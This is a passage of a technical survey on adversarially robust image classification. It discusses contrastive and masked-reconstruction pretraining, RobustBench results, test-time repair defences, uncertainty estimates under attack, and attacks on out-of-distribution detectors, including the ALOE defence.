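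After pretraining, they fine-tuned with TRADES, using the labels of all the training images. On CIFAR-10, pretraining raised robust accuracy under PGD from 49.4% with random starting weights to 52.8%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 79.9% to 82.2%. On CIFAR-100, it raised robust accuracy from 23.1% to 28.3%. The gain was smaller with a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, whose robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 55.5% to 56.7%.

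PGD can miss adversarial examples that a stronger test would find. AutoAttack, one such test, combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, an attack that searches for the smallest successful change, and an attack that uses no gradients. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021) applied AutoAttack to ResNet-18 networks after full adversarial fine-tuning. ACL scored 49.3% on CIFAR-10 and 23.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 46.2% and 21.6% for the supervised baseline. On CIFAR-10, both methods scored about 3.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so the advantage of pretraining doesn't seem to come from a weak attack.

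This comparison uses equal data but not equal computation. Jiang and colleagues pretrained for 1,000 passes through the data and fine-tuned for only 25. Each pretraining pass needs about 14 forward-and-backward computations per picture: five attack steps and one update for each of the two perturbed copies, and one update for each of the two clean copies. That makes about 14,000 per picture, compared with roughly 300 for fine-tuning if it uses the usual ten attack steps. Pretraining thus takes more than 40 times as much computation as the supervised training it improves, although one pretrained encoder can serve several later tasks. A fairer test would give the same amount of computation to a larger supervised network. Training the baseline 40 times longer would not be a good comparison, because adversarially trained networks tend to overfit.

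Pretraining helps much more when labels are scarce. Jiang and colleagues gave several methods all the CIFAR-10 training images but only some of the labels. One method, UAT++, uses the unlabelled images without a self-supervised task, partly by training a classifier on the labelled images and using it to predict the missing labels.

| Method (robust accuracy) | 10% of labels | 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|
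| UAT++ | 50.4% | 30.5% |
| With pretraining on Selfie, an earlier self-supervised task | 50.4% | 37.8% |
| With ACL pretraining | 51.1% | 50.7% |

All three methods had the same images, so the 20-point gain with 1% of the labels comes from how ACL used those images. With 10% of the labels, the gain was less than a point.

### Later contrastive methods

Much of the later work tries to reduce a conflict between contrastive learning and adversarial training. SimCLR needs strong crops and colour changes, but *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2023) argues that these are not necessarily best for adversarial training. Kim and colleagues' RoCL experiments support this concern. When they trained TRADES with the same augmentations as RoCL, its robust accuracy fell from 48.0% to 42.7%. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* (2022) instead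 changes the matching rule so that a perturbed copy no longer counts as an ordinary match. *ASTrA* (Chhipa, Vashishtha and colleagues, 2025) replaces fixed attack settings with ones that adapt to the image and the stage of training.

Encoders that learn robustness without labels have still lagged well behind those trained with supervision. *ProFeAT* reports such a gap for DeACL, a method that first trains an ordinary self-supervised encoder and then trains a robust one to imitate it. The gap was widest for larger networks, which also do best with supervised adversarial training.

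For OOD detection, Khalid and colleagues' *RODD* (2022) pretrained an encoder with adversarial contrastive learning, then fine-tuned it so that the representations of each class lay close to a single direction. It scored each new input by how well its representation aligned with these directions. The benchmark results are for unaltered OOD images, so they don't show whether the detector withstands an attacker. Adversarial pretraining doesn't guarantee that it will, because later fine-tuning may weaken the encoder's protection and an attacker can target the new score.

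### Reconstructing hidden parts of a picture

Contrastive learning isn't the only self-supervised task that researchers have combined with attacks. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, divide a picture into patches, hide 75% of them and perturb the rest. An encoder turns the visible patches into a representation z, from which a second network tries to reconstruct the original, unperturbed picture. The attack increases the reconstruction error, so it needs no labels. The training loss is

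‖x − x̂‖² + λ I(x + δ; z)

where x̂ is the reconstruction and I is mutual information. The second term penalizes the encoder for keeping information about its perturbed input. Reconstruction rewards it for keeping information about x, so the hope is that it will discard mainly δ. Xu and colleagues' simplest argument for this assumes that x and δ are independent, which is doubtful because the attack computes δ for each picture.

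Their ImageNet experiments help separate the effects of the self-supervised task and extra data, since every row below uses the same images. The classifier is a small vision transformer, fine-tuned for 100 epochs with a one-step attack.

| Pretraining | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| None | 31.4% |
| Ordinary training on clean pictures | 33.7% |
| Reconstruction without perturbations | 35.6% |
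| MIMIR | 37.2% |

Reconstruction alone accounts for 4.2 of the 5.8 points gained over no pretraining. The perturbations and the information penalty together add only 1.6. A stronger attack during fine-tuning and three times as many passes then raised the result from 37.2% to 46.1%, so improving the supervised stage helped more than all of the pretraining.

The amount of computation again differs, since the first row doesn't include the 800 pretraining passes. Xu and colleagues point out that each of these passes takes less computation than a fine-tuning pass because the encoder processes only a quarter of each picture.

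The benefit of pretraining also depends on how strong the baseline is. On CIFAR-10, pretraining raised a small transformer's accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.2% to 53.2%, but transformers are hard to train from scratch on so few images. An ordinary ResNet-18 with supervised adversarial training had already reached 46.2%. On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues also tested Swin-L, a large transformer with a design better suited to images. MIMIR scored 59.68%, compared with 59.56% for the best earlier result with that network. The difference is six of the 5,000 test images, although MIMIR used only 100 fine-tuning passes instead of 300.

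### Extra pictures and the leading results

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack and lowers a classifier's score when someone finds a stronger attack. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the leaderboard's most recent entries date from 2024. The leading results listed in 2025 and 2026 are therefore the same.

| Dataset | Limit ε | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Leading robust accuracy |
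|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The ImageNet figure may be too high. It comes from a network modified with MeanSparse, which damps small variations inside a trained network. Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack alone, but RobustBench lists another MeanSparse network with 75.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 73.1% under an attack adapted to the modification. The best CIFAR-10 classifier still gets about 26 of every 100 attacked pictures wrong, including six that it gets wrong without an attack.

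The leading CIFAR-10 classifier was trained with 300 million generated images, and the leading CIFAR-100 classifier with 50 million. The top entries differ in network size and training, so it is hard to tell from them how much the images contribute. A 2020 study on the leaderboard gives a better comparison because it trained the same large network, WideResNet-70-16, with and without additional data. The additional data raised robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.0% to 36.9% on CIFAR-100, the latter according to the RobustBench list for that dataset. These gains are more than twice those of ACL under AutoAttack.

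Smaller amounts of data also help. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) kept the method and the network fixed and varied only the number of added CIFAR-10 pictures. AutoAttack accuracy rose steadily:

| Added pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 55.4% |
| 50,000 | 58.1% |
| 100,000 | 60.0% |
| 200,000 | 61.3% |

A robust classifier can learn from extra images through ordinary supervised adversarial training, without a self-supervised task, if the images have labels. A classifier can guess labels for real unlabelled images, as in UAT++, or a generator can produce images of a requested class. The quality of the images seems to matter as well as their number. With a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, a 2021 entry reached 63.4% with 100 million generated images, while a 2023 entry that used better generators reached 67.3% with 20 million.

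Self-supervision plays no visible part in the leading CIFAR results. No title on the CIFAR-100 list mentions it, and only one on the CIFAR-10 list does, a 2020 study of self-supervised pretraining that ranks 71st with 51.6%, even though it combines three networks. Titles are an imperfect guide, but according to their notes, the top entries benefited from generated pictures rather than self-supervised pretraining. Self-supervision may contribute indirectly, since the 2023 entry used diffusion models, whose training is self-supervised in a broad sense, but that benefit reaches the classifier through additional training data rather than a familiarity signal.

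Robust classifiers are also still less accurate on unattacked inputs. Bunzel compared defended classifiers with undefended ones of the same or a similar design and found average losses of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

### Repairing a picture before classifying it

A self-supervised loss can also help after training. *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (Mao et al., 2021) uses a contrastive loss to repair images. Attacks on a classifier tend to raise this loss, so the method adjusts each incoming image until the loss falls, then classifies the result. This is the most direct attempt to use a familiarity signal to produce correct classifications.

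The repair searches for a second perturbation r:

r = argmin_{‖r‖ ≤ 2ε} L_s(x + r)

L_s is the contrastive loss, computed by a small network attached to the classifier's representation. The program adds random noise to the picture x and takes 40 gradient steps that lower L_s, keeping the total change r within 2ε. The classifier then labels x + r. The procedure doesn't require detecting an attack first, so the program treats every input the same way.

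Mao and colleagues added this repair to several adversarially trained classifiers. With the best of them, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 60.2% to 67.8% under AutoAttack and from 60.9% to 63.8% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. They also tried an attack that takes the contrastive loss into account by maximizing

L_c(x) − λ L_s(x)

where L_c is the classification error. Raising λ made the repair less useful but also weakened the attack on the classifier. The attacker did best with λ = 0, which means ignoring the defence. Mao and colleagues concluded that an attacker loses either way, because a limited perturbation can't serve both goals well.

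This argument is incomplete because the attacker can do better by looking for any picture that the classifier gets wrong after the repair, even if its contrastive loss is high. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, therefore attacked the complete system. To follow the gradient through the 40 repair steps, they approximated the repair as leaving the picture unchanged. They also averaged gradients over 16 runs to allow for the random choices.

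Robust accuracy fell to 58.4%. The same classifier without the repair scored 59.4% under a comparable attack, so the repair brought no benefit and made each prediction take 407 times as long. Croce and colleagues used batches of 50 images instead of the original study's 512, which might have weakened the defence but probably doesn't explain the drop, because their version matched the published results under the original type of attack.

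Croce and colleagues also found why AutoAttack, normally the stronger test, had seemed weaker than the Carlini–Wagner attack. Mao and colleagues had attacked the classifier alone and passed the results to the repair. By default, AutoAttack returns the original picture when it fails to fool the classifier. Since the classifier already withstood about 60% of the attacks, most of the pictures that reached the repair were unaltered. A failed perturbation might still have moved a picture close enough to another class that the repair could cause it to be misclassified. When Croce and colleagues kept these failed attempts, accuracy under the transferred attack fell from 67.0% to 63.9%, before they had targeted the repair itself.

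They re-evaluated nine test-time defences in all. Four of them, including the contrastive repair, adjust the picture to improve a signal of the kind used in detection:

| Signal that the repair improves | Reported robust accuracy | After re-evaluation | Same classifier without repair | Increase in prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
| Agreement between altered copies | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |
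| Output of a detector of attacked pictures | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
| Fit to a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |

The method in the second row is the closest to CADet, whose copy similarity also measures how well altered copies agree. The repair in the third row uses a network trained to tell attacked pictures from clean ones, and changes the input until the network classifies it as clean. An attacker who knew about this repair did more damage than it undid. The generative model gave the largest real improvement, from 0% to 33.7%, but adversarial training alone does better without slowing down predictions.

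Croce and colleagues still regard test-time defences as promising. They recommend testing them with attacks on the full system and with black-box attacks, which don't need gradients. When an adaptive attack does less damage than one that ignores the defence, as happened in the original study of contrastive repair, it is a sign that the test was too weak.

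## Whether uncertainty estimates rise under attack

If a classifier's uncertainty rose whenever someone had altered a picture, the system could decline to answer, which would be simpler than adding a repair step or a separate detector. In published experiments, uncertainty on attacked pictures sometimes rises and sometimes falls. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how uncertainty is measured, how strong the attack is and which network is attacked.

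Results on ImageNet-A don't show whether uncertainty estimates rise under attack. Nobody altered its pictures to fool a network, although people often call them natural adversarial examples. A classifier that is suitably unsure about these pictures may still be confidently wrong on images altered by a PGD attack.

### Uncertainty from several predictions

Several predictions for the same picture can show whether a 50–50 answer reflects an ambiguous picture or a lack of relevant training data, which a single list of class probabilities can't do. One way to get them is to train an ensemble, a set of networks of the same kind that start from different random weights. Another way, which takes less computation, uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but if they leave it on, each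 pass through the network gives a slightly different prediction.

With T predictions p₁ to p_T and their average p̄, the usual measures are the entropy and the mutual information:

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

I = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)

The entropy of the average prediction, H(p̄), is high when the averaged probabilities are spread over several classes. Mutual information is H(p̄) minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, so it measures how much they disagree. Researchers usually interpret it as epistemic uncertainty. The table shows three pairs of predictions for a classifier with two classes, horse and frog.

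| Probability of "horse" in the two predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 99% and 99% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

The first two pairs have the same average prediction, so the entropy of that average is the same for both. Their mutual information differs because both predictions in the first pair are uncertain in the same way, while those in the second are confident but contradict each other. An attacker altering a picture of a frog would want the classifier to produce the third pair.

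Dirichlet models are meant to get the same information from a single pass. The network outputs a positive number α_c for each class, and together these numbers describe a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class c is α_c/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the α's and represents the total evidence. With two classes, horse and frog, (50, 50) and (1, 1) both give a 50–50 prediction. But (50, 50) represents near certainty that the picture is ambiguous, with a mutual information of 0.005, while (1, 1) makes every split between horse and frog equally plausible, with a mutual information of 0.19.

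### Entropy and disagreement can move in opposite directions

Using uncertainty to detect attacks assumes that attacked pictures lie away from the training data, where a model has little information. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, argue that mutual information should then work better than entropy, which also rises on ordinary ambiguous pictures. They tested this on handwritten digits. Both measures rose when they blended two digits pixel by pixel, which gives an image unlike any real digit. When they instead blended the digits inside a network that had learned to generate them, the result was a plausible but ambiguous digit, and only entropy rose.

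Their more realistic test used photographs of cats and dogs. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, added dropout before a new final layer and averaged 20 passes. The attacks were a one-step attack and two iterative ones: the basic iterative method, which resembles PGD without the random start, and a version with momentum. The detector had to separate attacked pictures from ordinary and noisy ones. These are the results at the smaller of two attack sizes:

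| Attack | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 56% | 42.6% | 55.7% |
| Basic iterative | 90% | 7.1% | 72.8% |
| Iterative with momentum | 92% | 4.8% | 65.7% |

This study therefore supports both sides of the dispute. Mutual information rose under the iterative attacks, but not enough to detect them reliably, and it detected the one-step attack about as well as guessing. Entropy fell so consistently under the iterative attacks that a detector looking for unusually *low* entropy would have reached about 93% to 95%. If both changes occur on the same image, the individual passes must become much more confident while agreeing less with one another.

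Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, so an attack that drives this entropy close to zero also drives mutual information close to zero. If the averaged prediction is 99% frog, mutual information is at most 0.06.

Smith and Gal report another weakness, which they call holes in the uncertainty. By searching the digit generator, they found images that looked like nonsense but that the dropout network classified confidently. An attacker could look for these holes. Combining several dropout networks removed some of them, probably because networks with different starting weights are overconfident in different places. Smith and Gal also conclude that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones, but in their cats-and-dogs experiment the basic iterative attack changed the label more often with dropout on (90% of cases) than with it off (76%).

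### Dirichlet models and CLIP

In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested four Dirichlet models and found that none reliably detected PGD attacks. They measured uncertainty by the differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, which is high when the distribution spreads over many possible sets of class probabilities. Of the four models, PostNet estimates how densely the training data fill the region around an input, PriorNet trains on both in-distribution and OOD images, DDNet learns to imitate an ensemble, and EvNet learns directly from the labels.

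They limited the attack by the Euclidean length of the whole change rather than by the largest change to any pixel. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a length of 0.2 on a CIFAR-10 picture is equivalent to changing every value by about 1 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, and a length of 4 is equivalent to changing every value by about 18. The table gives the AUPR for telling attacked pictures from unaltered ones.

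| Model | Length 0.2 | Length 1 | Length 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 66.9% | 32.9% | 31.2% |
| PriorNet | 56.0% | 49.2% | 35.4% |
| DDNet | 60.5% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| EvNet | 46.9% | 46.3% | 42.5% |

With equal numbers of attacked and unaltered pictures, guessing gives an AUPR of about 50%. The lowest possible AUPR is 1 − log 2, or about 31%, which a detector gets by ranking every attacked picture as more certain than every unaltered one. PostNet and DDNet came very close to this minimum for the largest changes, so their uncertainty fell on nearly every attacked picture. Kopetzki and colleagues had expected larger changes to be easier to detect, because they take the picture further from the training data.

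PostNet behaved as expected on one kind of data, measurements from an electric motor, where the inputs have no upper or lower limit. Its AUPR rose to 99.0% at the largest attack size, but at small attack sizes it was no better than guessing here either. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that density estimation works better for tables of measurements than for images.

In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) found the same drop in uncertainty in CLIP, an encoder trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing its representation with those of sentences such as "This is a photo of a dog". A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities, and Lu and colleagues measured the entropy of those probabilities. They ran PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack for 100 steps each on 16 datasets,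 with ε at only 1/255. On most of the datasets, accuracy and entropy both fell under all three attacks. The drop is therefore not limited to one attack, or to small classifiers trained on a few classes.

They also propose a remedy, which reads CLIP's similarities as the α's of a Dirichlet distribution. During fine-tuning on attacked pictures, an extra loss term penalizes differences between the distributions for a picture before and after the attack. It covers the total evidence as well as the class probabilities. The fine-tuned model no longer became more certain under attack in the way the original did, but the gain in robustness was modest:

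| Model (average over 16 datasets) | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.5% | 0.5% |
| Fine-tuned on attacked pictures | 43.8% | 28.7% |
| With the Dirichlet term | 54.2% | 30.6% |

The Dirichlet term helped mainly by preserving accuracy on unaltered pictures. It added about 10 points there and 2 under attack. The best earlier method in the comparison had already reached 30.5% under AutoAttack.

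### How far the attack goes past the boundary

Attack strength can explain much of the conflict. Suppose an attack gradually changes a picture of a horse until a two-class network classifies it as a frog. PGD tries to increase the loss, which is −log of the probability the network assigns to "horse".

| Point in the attack | Horse | Frog | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 95% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
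| At the boundary | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Well past it | 1% | 99% | 4.61 | 0.06 |

As an attack changes an image, the entropy of the prediction rises until the image reaches the boundary between the classes, then falls. An attack too weak to move the image much past the boundary leaves the prediction uncertain. PGD continues past the boundary because the loss keeps increasing there, so with enough steps and a large enough perturbation limit, it ends in a region where the network is confidently wrong.

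Three of the Dirichlet models fit this pattern, with detection somewhat better than guessing at small attack sizes and worse than guessing at large ones. Two of them also detected a one-step attack better than they detected PGD. The clearest evidence comes from *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024), which kept the networks and the 8/255 limit fixed and changed the attack. It counted only successful attacks on pictures that the network had originally classified correctly. A one-step attack raised the network's entropy, and PGD lowered it.

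An attack's strength depends on how far it can push an image past the particular network's decision boundary, so the size limit alone is a poor guide. PGD at 1/255 cut CLIP's average accuracy from 64.5% to 3.5%, but an adversarially trained classifier would lose little accuracy at that size.

The fall in entropy is also less inevitable than the two-class example suggests. With ten classes, an attack could bring the probability of "horse" almost to zero and leave the other nine at 11% each, which gives a high loss and an entropy of 2.2. The loss doesn't require attacks to push towards one wrong class, though in practice they usually do.

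The result also depends on which network the attacker targets. Schweighofer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks and attacked only one member. Under PGD, the entropy of that member's predictions fell, while the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction rose slightly. Measures of disagreement between the networks detected PGD best, presumably because the attack changed the target's predictions more than those of the other nine. They expected similar results from an attack on the whole ensemble but did not test this. An attacker who optimized against all ten networks would probably leave much less disagreement.

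Reversing the detector so that it flags unusually confident predictions worked best under PGD. Schweighofer and colleagues advise against relying on this, because an attacker could add a condition that keeps the entropy close to its original value. The reversed detector would also fail against one-step attacks, which raise entropy instead of lowering it.

The measure that best detected attacks was not the best at detecting unfamiliar pictures. Across 16 pairs of familiar and OOD datasets, a measure of disagreement between networks came first only once, although researchers often recommend such measures for OOD detection. Total uncertainty, which also includes each network's own uncertainty about the picture, usually did better. A detector for both new classes and PGD attacks would therefore need more than one of these scores, even if the attacks were not designed to evade it.

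### Adversarial training and steadier uncertainty

A developer could try to stop an attacker from changing the uncertainty estimate, instead of hoping that it will rise. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that adversarial training already does this without a special defence. They measure the uncertainty span of a picture, which is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy that an attacker can produce within the limit ε.

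Their argument considers two classes and unlimited data. Let z be the true probability that a picture is a horse. Ordinary training leads the network to predict z. Under adversarial training, the attacker can lower the predicted probability of the correct class by some amount β, so the network instead minimizes

−z log(a − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − a − β)

where a is the predicted probability of "horse" before the attack. Setting the derivative to zero gives

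a = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 90% and β = 20 points, the network predicts 74% instead of 90%, and its entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57. Adversarial training thus makes a network less confident than it should be. Ledda and colleagues infer that an attacker who wants to create false confidence must raise the network's confidence by more. Creating doubt is also harder, because uncertainty is highest at the decision boundary and an attacker can move fewer pictures there.

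The second half of this argument is weaker than the first. If the attacker can still shift the prediction by 20 points, the adversarially trained network's prediction ranges from 54% to 94%, with entropies between 0.23 and 0.69. The ordinary network's prediction ranges from 70% to 100%, with entropies between 0 and 0.61. Adversarial training therefore narrows the entropy range but raises its maximum. The maximum falls only if training also reduces β, which the derivation takes as given.

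Ledda and colleagues attacked the entropy of 23 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, using 150 steps of PGD. Excluding one network whose gradients may make this kind of attack unreliable, the average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10, where the maximum entropy is 2.3, and from 1.3 to 2.3 on ImageNet, where it is 6.9. The networks were mostly underconfident, as the theory predicts, but half of those on ImageNet became overconfident when the attacker pushed entropy down. The experiments included no undefended classifier, so they don't measure how much adversarial training contributed to these results.

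An estimate with a small span is also not necessarily useful. The ResNet-18 with the smallest reliable span on CIFAR-10 was right 85.7% of the time, but its average confidence was only about 47%. A network that gave every picture the same entropy would have a span of zero, but its entropy could not be used to decide which pictures to flag.

This may explain why adversarial training did not help the Dirichlet models recognize attacks, even though it made their classifications more robust. An attack that can't change the uncertainty estimate can't be detected from it. The benefit has to come from the classifier making fewer mistakes, and from the remaining mistakes still ranking among the most uncertain predictions.

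### Declining to answer under attack

Selective classification tests that ranking. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared adversarially trained networks by how well they choose which attacked pictures to leave unanswered. A network's coverage is the share of pictures it answers, and its generalized risk at a given coverage is the share of *all* pictures that it answers wrongly. Averaging this risk over every coverage from 0% to 100% gives the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), and lower is better.

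Suppose a network classifies four pictures and gets one wrong. If the wrong answer is the least certain, the generalized risk is 0, 0, 0 and 25% as the network answers one, two, three and four pictures, for an average of 6.25%. If the wrong answer is the most certain, the risk is 25% throughout. AUGRC therefore depends on the number of errors as well as on their ranking. With an error rate e, and A as the chance that a random correct answer is more certain than a random wrong one,

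AUGRC = ½e² + e(1 − e)(1 − A)

Sournac and colleagues' own method, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), uses a Dirichlet model with parameters α. It learns the labels from unaltered images, and a second loss term penalizes changes in log α under attack. The logarithm makes this penalty sensitive to proportional changes. If an attack turns α = (20, 2, 2) into (10, 1, 1), the class probabilities stay the same, but the evidence halves and every log α drops by 0.69. The attack used in training is designed to make the change in log α as large as possible, so it targets the evidence directly rather than only the predicted class.

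Each method was trained on CIFAR-10 with the same large network and four ways of altering the training images. The table shows average results on unaltered images and under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255. AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training, and IKL-AT is a 2024 method with a modified loss.

| Training | Accuracy | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
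| Plain adversarial training | 68.05% | 7.85% |
| Plain adversarial training with AWP | 68.07% | 8.02% |
| IKL-AT | 69.90% | 8.00% |
| TRADES with AWP | 70.29% | 7.68% |
| EV-AT | 71.84% | 6.52% |

EV-AT was 3.8 points more accurate than plain adversarial training and lowered AUGRC by 1.3 points. Accuracy and AUGRC don't always improve together, since IKL-AT was more accurate than plain adversarial training but had a slightly worse AUGRC.

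Part of EV-AT's advantage depends on AWP. With one of the four recipes, EV-AT without AWP did worse than plain training, with an AUGRC of 8.21% compared with 7.93%. AWP did not help plain training, so the combination seems to matter. Removing the term that compares log α before and after the attack hurt far more, cutting average accuracy from 71.5% to 20.1%.

The AUGRC formula can be used to separate the effect of better ranking from that of fewer errors. The last column below is calculated from the published accuracy and AUGRC under AutoAttack for the most basic recipe.

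| Training | Accuracy under attack | AUGRC under attack | Implied chance that a correct answer is more certain than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 51.6% | 12.3% | 97.5% |
| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 11.3% | 93.2% |
| EV-AT | 55.4% | 10.7% | 97.0% |

EV-AT's improvement over plain adversarial training here comes entirely from making fewer errors, since it ranks errors marginally worse. The same calculation gives a slightly worse ranking with a second recipe and a slightly better one with a third. EV-AT clearly ranks errors better than IKL-AT does. Sournac and colleagues have good evidence that some newer training methods improve robustness but make uncertainty estimates worse, and that EV-AT avoids this. They have much weaker evidence that EV-AT ranks errors better than plain adversarial training.

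These rankings look surprisingly good for networks under attack, since the same calculation gives plain adversarial training only 87% on unaltered pictures. The likely reason is that AutoAttack tries only to change the predicted class. On a robust network, it may move a picture only just past the decision boundary, where entropy is high. By default it also returns the original picture when it fails, so most of the correct answers would come from unaltered pictures. An attack that also tried to keep entropy low would be a harder test.

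A method can have a high average and still make a few very confident errors, which are enough to exceed a strict limit on risk. With risk capped at 5% under AutoAttack, three of the strongest earlier methods could classify only 18% to 26% of the images, while EV-AT could classify substantially more.

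## Attacks aimed at the detector itself

An attacker facing a system that rejects doubtful inputs can target the detector as well as the classifier. Very small changes to an input can shift its familiarity score enough to defeat most detectors. Researchers have hardened detectors by retraining the network on attacked images or by smoothing the score without retraining the network. Against attacks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the best retrained detector described below still works fairly well, but the smoothed scores do little better than guessing.

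### Accepting the unfamiliar and rejecting the familiar

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, illustrate two failures with a system that reads road signs. In the first, someone slightly alters a picture of a mailbox, the detector accepts it as familiar, and the classifier labels it as a known sign, such as a stop sign. In the second, the detector rejects a slightly altered stop sign, so the system doesn't act on it.

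If S is the familiarity score, the two attacks search for

max S(x + δ) for an unfamiliar x, and min S(x + δ) for a familiar x,

over all changes δ of size at most ε. A slightly altered mailbox is still a mailbox, so a correct detector would treat it the same way before and after the change. Some tests alter both kinds of picture at once, which is harder for the detector because the scores move towards each other from both sides.

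An attacker may also want the classifier to mislabel a picture of a known class without the detector flagging it. Early research focused on this case.

### Detectors that failed against informed attackers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods from seven papers for detecting adversarial images. They considered attackers who don't know a detector is present, attackers who know its design but not its exact parameters, and attackers who know everything about it. Against fully informed attackers, five detectors gave no added protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

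One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested adds an extra class for adversarial images to a classifier of handwritten digits. It caught 98.5% of the attacks that weren't designed to evade it. An attack designed to evade it succeeded every time, and its changes to the images were only about 10% larger on average than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the supposed signs of adversarial images came from particular attacks. They also found that testing a detector with the most obvious attack often made it look much stronger than it was.

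Large pretrained encoders did not solve the problem. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) used a large vision transformer to distinguish CIFAR-100 images, the familiar data, from CIFAR-10 images. The model reached an AUROC of 97.98% with the Mahalanobis score, above an estimated 96% for humans. Fort then altered 128 of the CIFAR-10 images by at most 1/255.

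| Score (AUROC) | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.28% | 27.48% |
| Mahalanobis | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.11% | 71.84% |
| CLIP with class names | 94.68% | below 10% |

The relative Mahalanobis distance is a picture's distance to the nearest class minus its distance to the training data as a whole. A change that lowers both distances equally therefore doesn't affect the score, which may explain why this version held up better under attack. Averaging the relative scores of two networks raised the AUROC under attack further, from about 70% for either network alone to 78.64%. But on house numbers, which are far-OOD, the attack lowered even the relative distance's AUROC from 97.19% to 43.22%.

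Part of this weakness comes from picture size. The transformer takes 384-by-384-pixel pictures, so Fort enlarged the CIFAR pictures before attacking them, which gave the attack 144 times as many pixels to change. When the attack could change only the original small pictures, the Mahalanobis score still had an AUROC of 93.11%. A system that receives small pictures and enlarges them itself would therefore be harder to attack than the table suggests, at least at this limit.

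Recent detectors fail in the same way. *TriScore* (2026) proposes a detector that combines energy with two other signals. It reports how often an attack produced an image that was both misclassified and undetected, with the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms.

| Network | Attack on the classifier only | Best attack on classifier and detector |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% |
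| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% |

Someone who read only the first column would think the detector protects Swin-T well. An informed attack can also give misleading results if it puts too much weight on evading the detector. Attacks weighted this way succeeded on only 15% to 24% of pictures. *Learning to Verify* (2026) therefore recommends attacking each detector directly and reporting how well the attack worked.

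Distance scores are no safer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies images that an attacker changes heavily while keeping the network's prediction the same. A Mahalanobis detector caught all of them at first, but none once the attacker accounted for the detector. This adjustment barely reduced the attack's success.

### ALOE: training on attacked pictures of both kinds

Chen, Li and colleagues' defence, ALOE, extends outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give equal probabilities to a varied collection of outliers. During training, ALOE repeats these steps:

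1. It perturbs each familiar picture to raise the classification error, as in ordinary adversarial training.
2. It perturbs each outlier to make the classifier's probabilities as unequal as possible.
3. It updates the network to classify the perturbed familiar pictures correctly and to give equal probabilities to the perturbed outliers.

For a familiar picture x with class y, an outlier o and n classes, the network minimizes the average of

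max [−log p_y(x + δ)] + λ · max [−(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ(o + δ)]

with λ = 0.5 and a separate δ for each picture. With three classes, the second bracket is 1.10 when the probabilities are equal. If the attack pushes a picture of an apple to 98%, 1% and 1%, it rises to 3.08, and training pushes the probabilities back towards equality.

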